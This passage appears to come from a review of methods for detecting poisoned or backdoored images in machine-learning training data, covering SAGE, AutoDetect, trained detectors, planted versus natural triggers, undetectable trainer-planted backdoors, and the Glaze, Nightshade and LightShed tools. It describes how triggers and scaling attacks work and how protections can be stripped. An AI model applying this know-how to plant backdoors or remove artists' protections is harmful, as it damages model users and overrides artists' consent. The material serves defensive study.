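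The main difficulty is finding the two altered examples. Zeng and colleagues found that experts who inspected images by eye missed most alterations of this kind, and such mistakes can badly weaken detection. Han and colleagues cite a finding that one altered image among 100 supposedly clean ones pushed another detector's performance below random guessing. They did not test how such mistakes affect SAGE. They also did not test an attacker who makes the altered images unlike one another, which they describe as a threat to the method's central premise.

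A scaling scan could supply the missing examples. If a reviewer has confirmed a few hidden pictures, the team could shrink those files with the vulnerable method and use the results as verified poison to search for similar images that the attacker didn't hide. Nobody appears to have tried this. The choice of clean examples also matters, since SAGE removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues picked the examples at random instead of taking two per class.

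### Detectors for particular alterations

Other recent detectors look for one kind of change. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja et al., 2025) searches for conspicuous patches in the training data of object detectors, models that locate and name the objects in a picture. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on ordinary photographs, the autoencoder rebuilds familiar content well and unusual content badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every 25×25-pixel area and scores the image by its worst area, because averaging over the whole image could hide a small patch.

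The researchers put a colourful 25×25-pixel patch at a random place in 320×320-pixel images. They measured how often an image with the patch scored higher than one without it. This happened 96.5% and 97.0% of the time on two standard datasets, and 94.1% of the time on a small set of military and civilian vehicles. The test set contained every picture both with and without the patch, so these figures don't show how many false alarms a threshold would produce in a real collection. A one-pixel trigger would probably be too small for this method to detect.

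Liezenga and colleagues wanted a tool that reports patches without automatically erasing them, because a defender may want to know what an opponent is attempting. Their crude attack never succeeded on much more than half of the test images, and it reached that rate only after they altered 40% of the training data, which also made the model noticeably worse on clean pictures.

A more general approach is to train a detector on known attacks. Gupta and Passerone did this in a June 2026 paper for large image collections that software assembles without human labels. They used ImageBind, an existing model, to produce a representation of each image, then trained a standard classifier to separate altered images from clean ones. They tried four types of classifier, each with five amounts of training data, and used 176,200 images from three datasets with three attacks. A support vector machine, which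 draws a boundary between the two groups, did best, including on two datasets that it had not trained on. For a new attack, a team can train another detector and add it to the existing ones, but somebody must first recognise the attack and collect examples.

A detector's high accuracy can mean little if it was trained on the same attack it is tested on. Hapuarachchi and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise their faint disturbances, and it classified 99.11% to 99.97% of test images correctly. They had altered half the images in both the training and the test data in the same way. The attack they describe adds the same disturbance to all signs of one type, which probably made the pattern easy to learn.

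They also found that converting the training images to grey and varying their colours restored accuracy from 10.6% to 96.05%. A developer who only wants a working model could stop there, but as with robust scaling, the recovery would not show whether the images had been altered.

### Planted and natural patterns

Even a perfect trigger detector might not show that somebody planted the triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify any image with an added hat as a cat. But people also photograph cats in hats, and those pictures could have entered the dataset without an attacker.

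Datasets can contain natural triggers even when nobody has tampered with them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a network trained on the unmodified ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball", and antlers make a network trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one. They support this with persuasive examples rather than a formal proof. Each kind of defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate.

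| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images lie apart from clean ones in the model's representation | Spectral signatures | The attacker keeps the groups close together |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | Searches for such patterns | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Altered images don't help the model classify clean ones | Methods that look for groups of images that don't support each other | The altered images keep correct labels |
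| Enough unaltered images show every useful feature | Voting among separately trained networks | Some useful features are rare |

Huang and colleagues' check found an unintended backdoor in CC3M that training and releasing a model had not revealed. The finding was useful to developers regardless of anyone's intention, because a person who discovers an accidental trigger can exploit it just as well as a planted one. But it would have been misleading as evidence of tampering.

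Khaddaj and colleagues answer their own objection with a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much a model's output changes when its training set gains one more image with that feature:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is the model's average output on images with the feature after training on k such images. A picture of a rare dog breed has a strong effect on how well the model recognises that breed, while another picture with grass in it changes very little.

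To estimate these effects, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each experiment. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one case. In all eight experiments, a network trained on the rest classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, about the same as for clean images. One experiment had so many altered images that one more made no difference, and the assumption failed until the researchers trained on smaller parts of the data.

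If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method flags the natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the stronger feature would also make a better trigger. That is reasonable for someone who wants a safe model, but a publisher who has to say whether anyone altered the files would wrongly report natural features, such as tennis balls, as tampering.

The publisher can also reply that the argument applies only to someone who has just the pictures and labels and doesn't know where they came from. Other evidence can show whether an image was tampered with. No ordinary photograph turns into a different picture when software shrinks it, and no camera puts two unrelated scenes into one HDR file, so scaling attacks are unusually easy to prove. Proving that someone added a plain trigger may require a witness or a record. An untouched copy from the photographer, for example,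 would show whether the cat was wearing a hat.

Checking the data also can't rule out a backdoor added by a dishonest trainer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a trainer can add one by manipulating the random numbers used in training, even if everything else follows the agreed procedure.

### Images that artists alter on purpose

Some people alter their own pictures to protect them. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in early 2024, two free tools for artists who don't want AI companies to train on their work. Glaze makes small changes that mislead a model about an artist's style, so the model learns to imitate it badly. Nightshade is meant to damage the model itself. For example, a model may learn something closer to a leather handbag from a picture that people still see as a cow in a field.

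Nightshade is data poisoning by the definition used here. An artist can argue that the company took the picture without permission and can avoid any harm by leaving it out. A developer may reply that an altered picture can enter a dataset through a third party, and that the damage also affects people who copied nothing, such as a university group training on a public collection. Both arguments have force, and detecting an altered picture doesn't settle which is right.

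In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, which learns to recognise the changes that tools like Nightshade typically make to pictures. In their tests, it detected nearly all Nightshade images and could also remove much of the protection. The researchers presented the work as a warning to artists not to rely too heavily on these tools, but a company that wants to ignore an artist's wishes could also use LightShed.

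A flag from a tool like this shows that a file was probably altered, but not that anyone meant harm. If a painting in a web collection is glazed, the painter most likely glazed it before putting it online. The sensible response is to set the picture aside, look for its source and licence, and leave it out if the artist has not agreed to its use. Stripping the protection to train on the picture would erase the only sign in the file that the artist objected.
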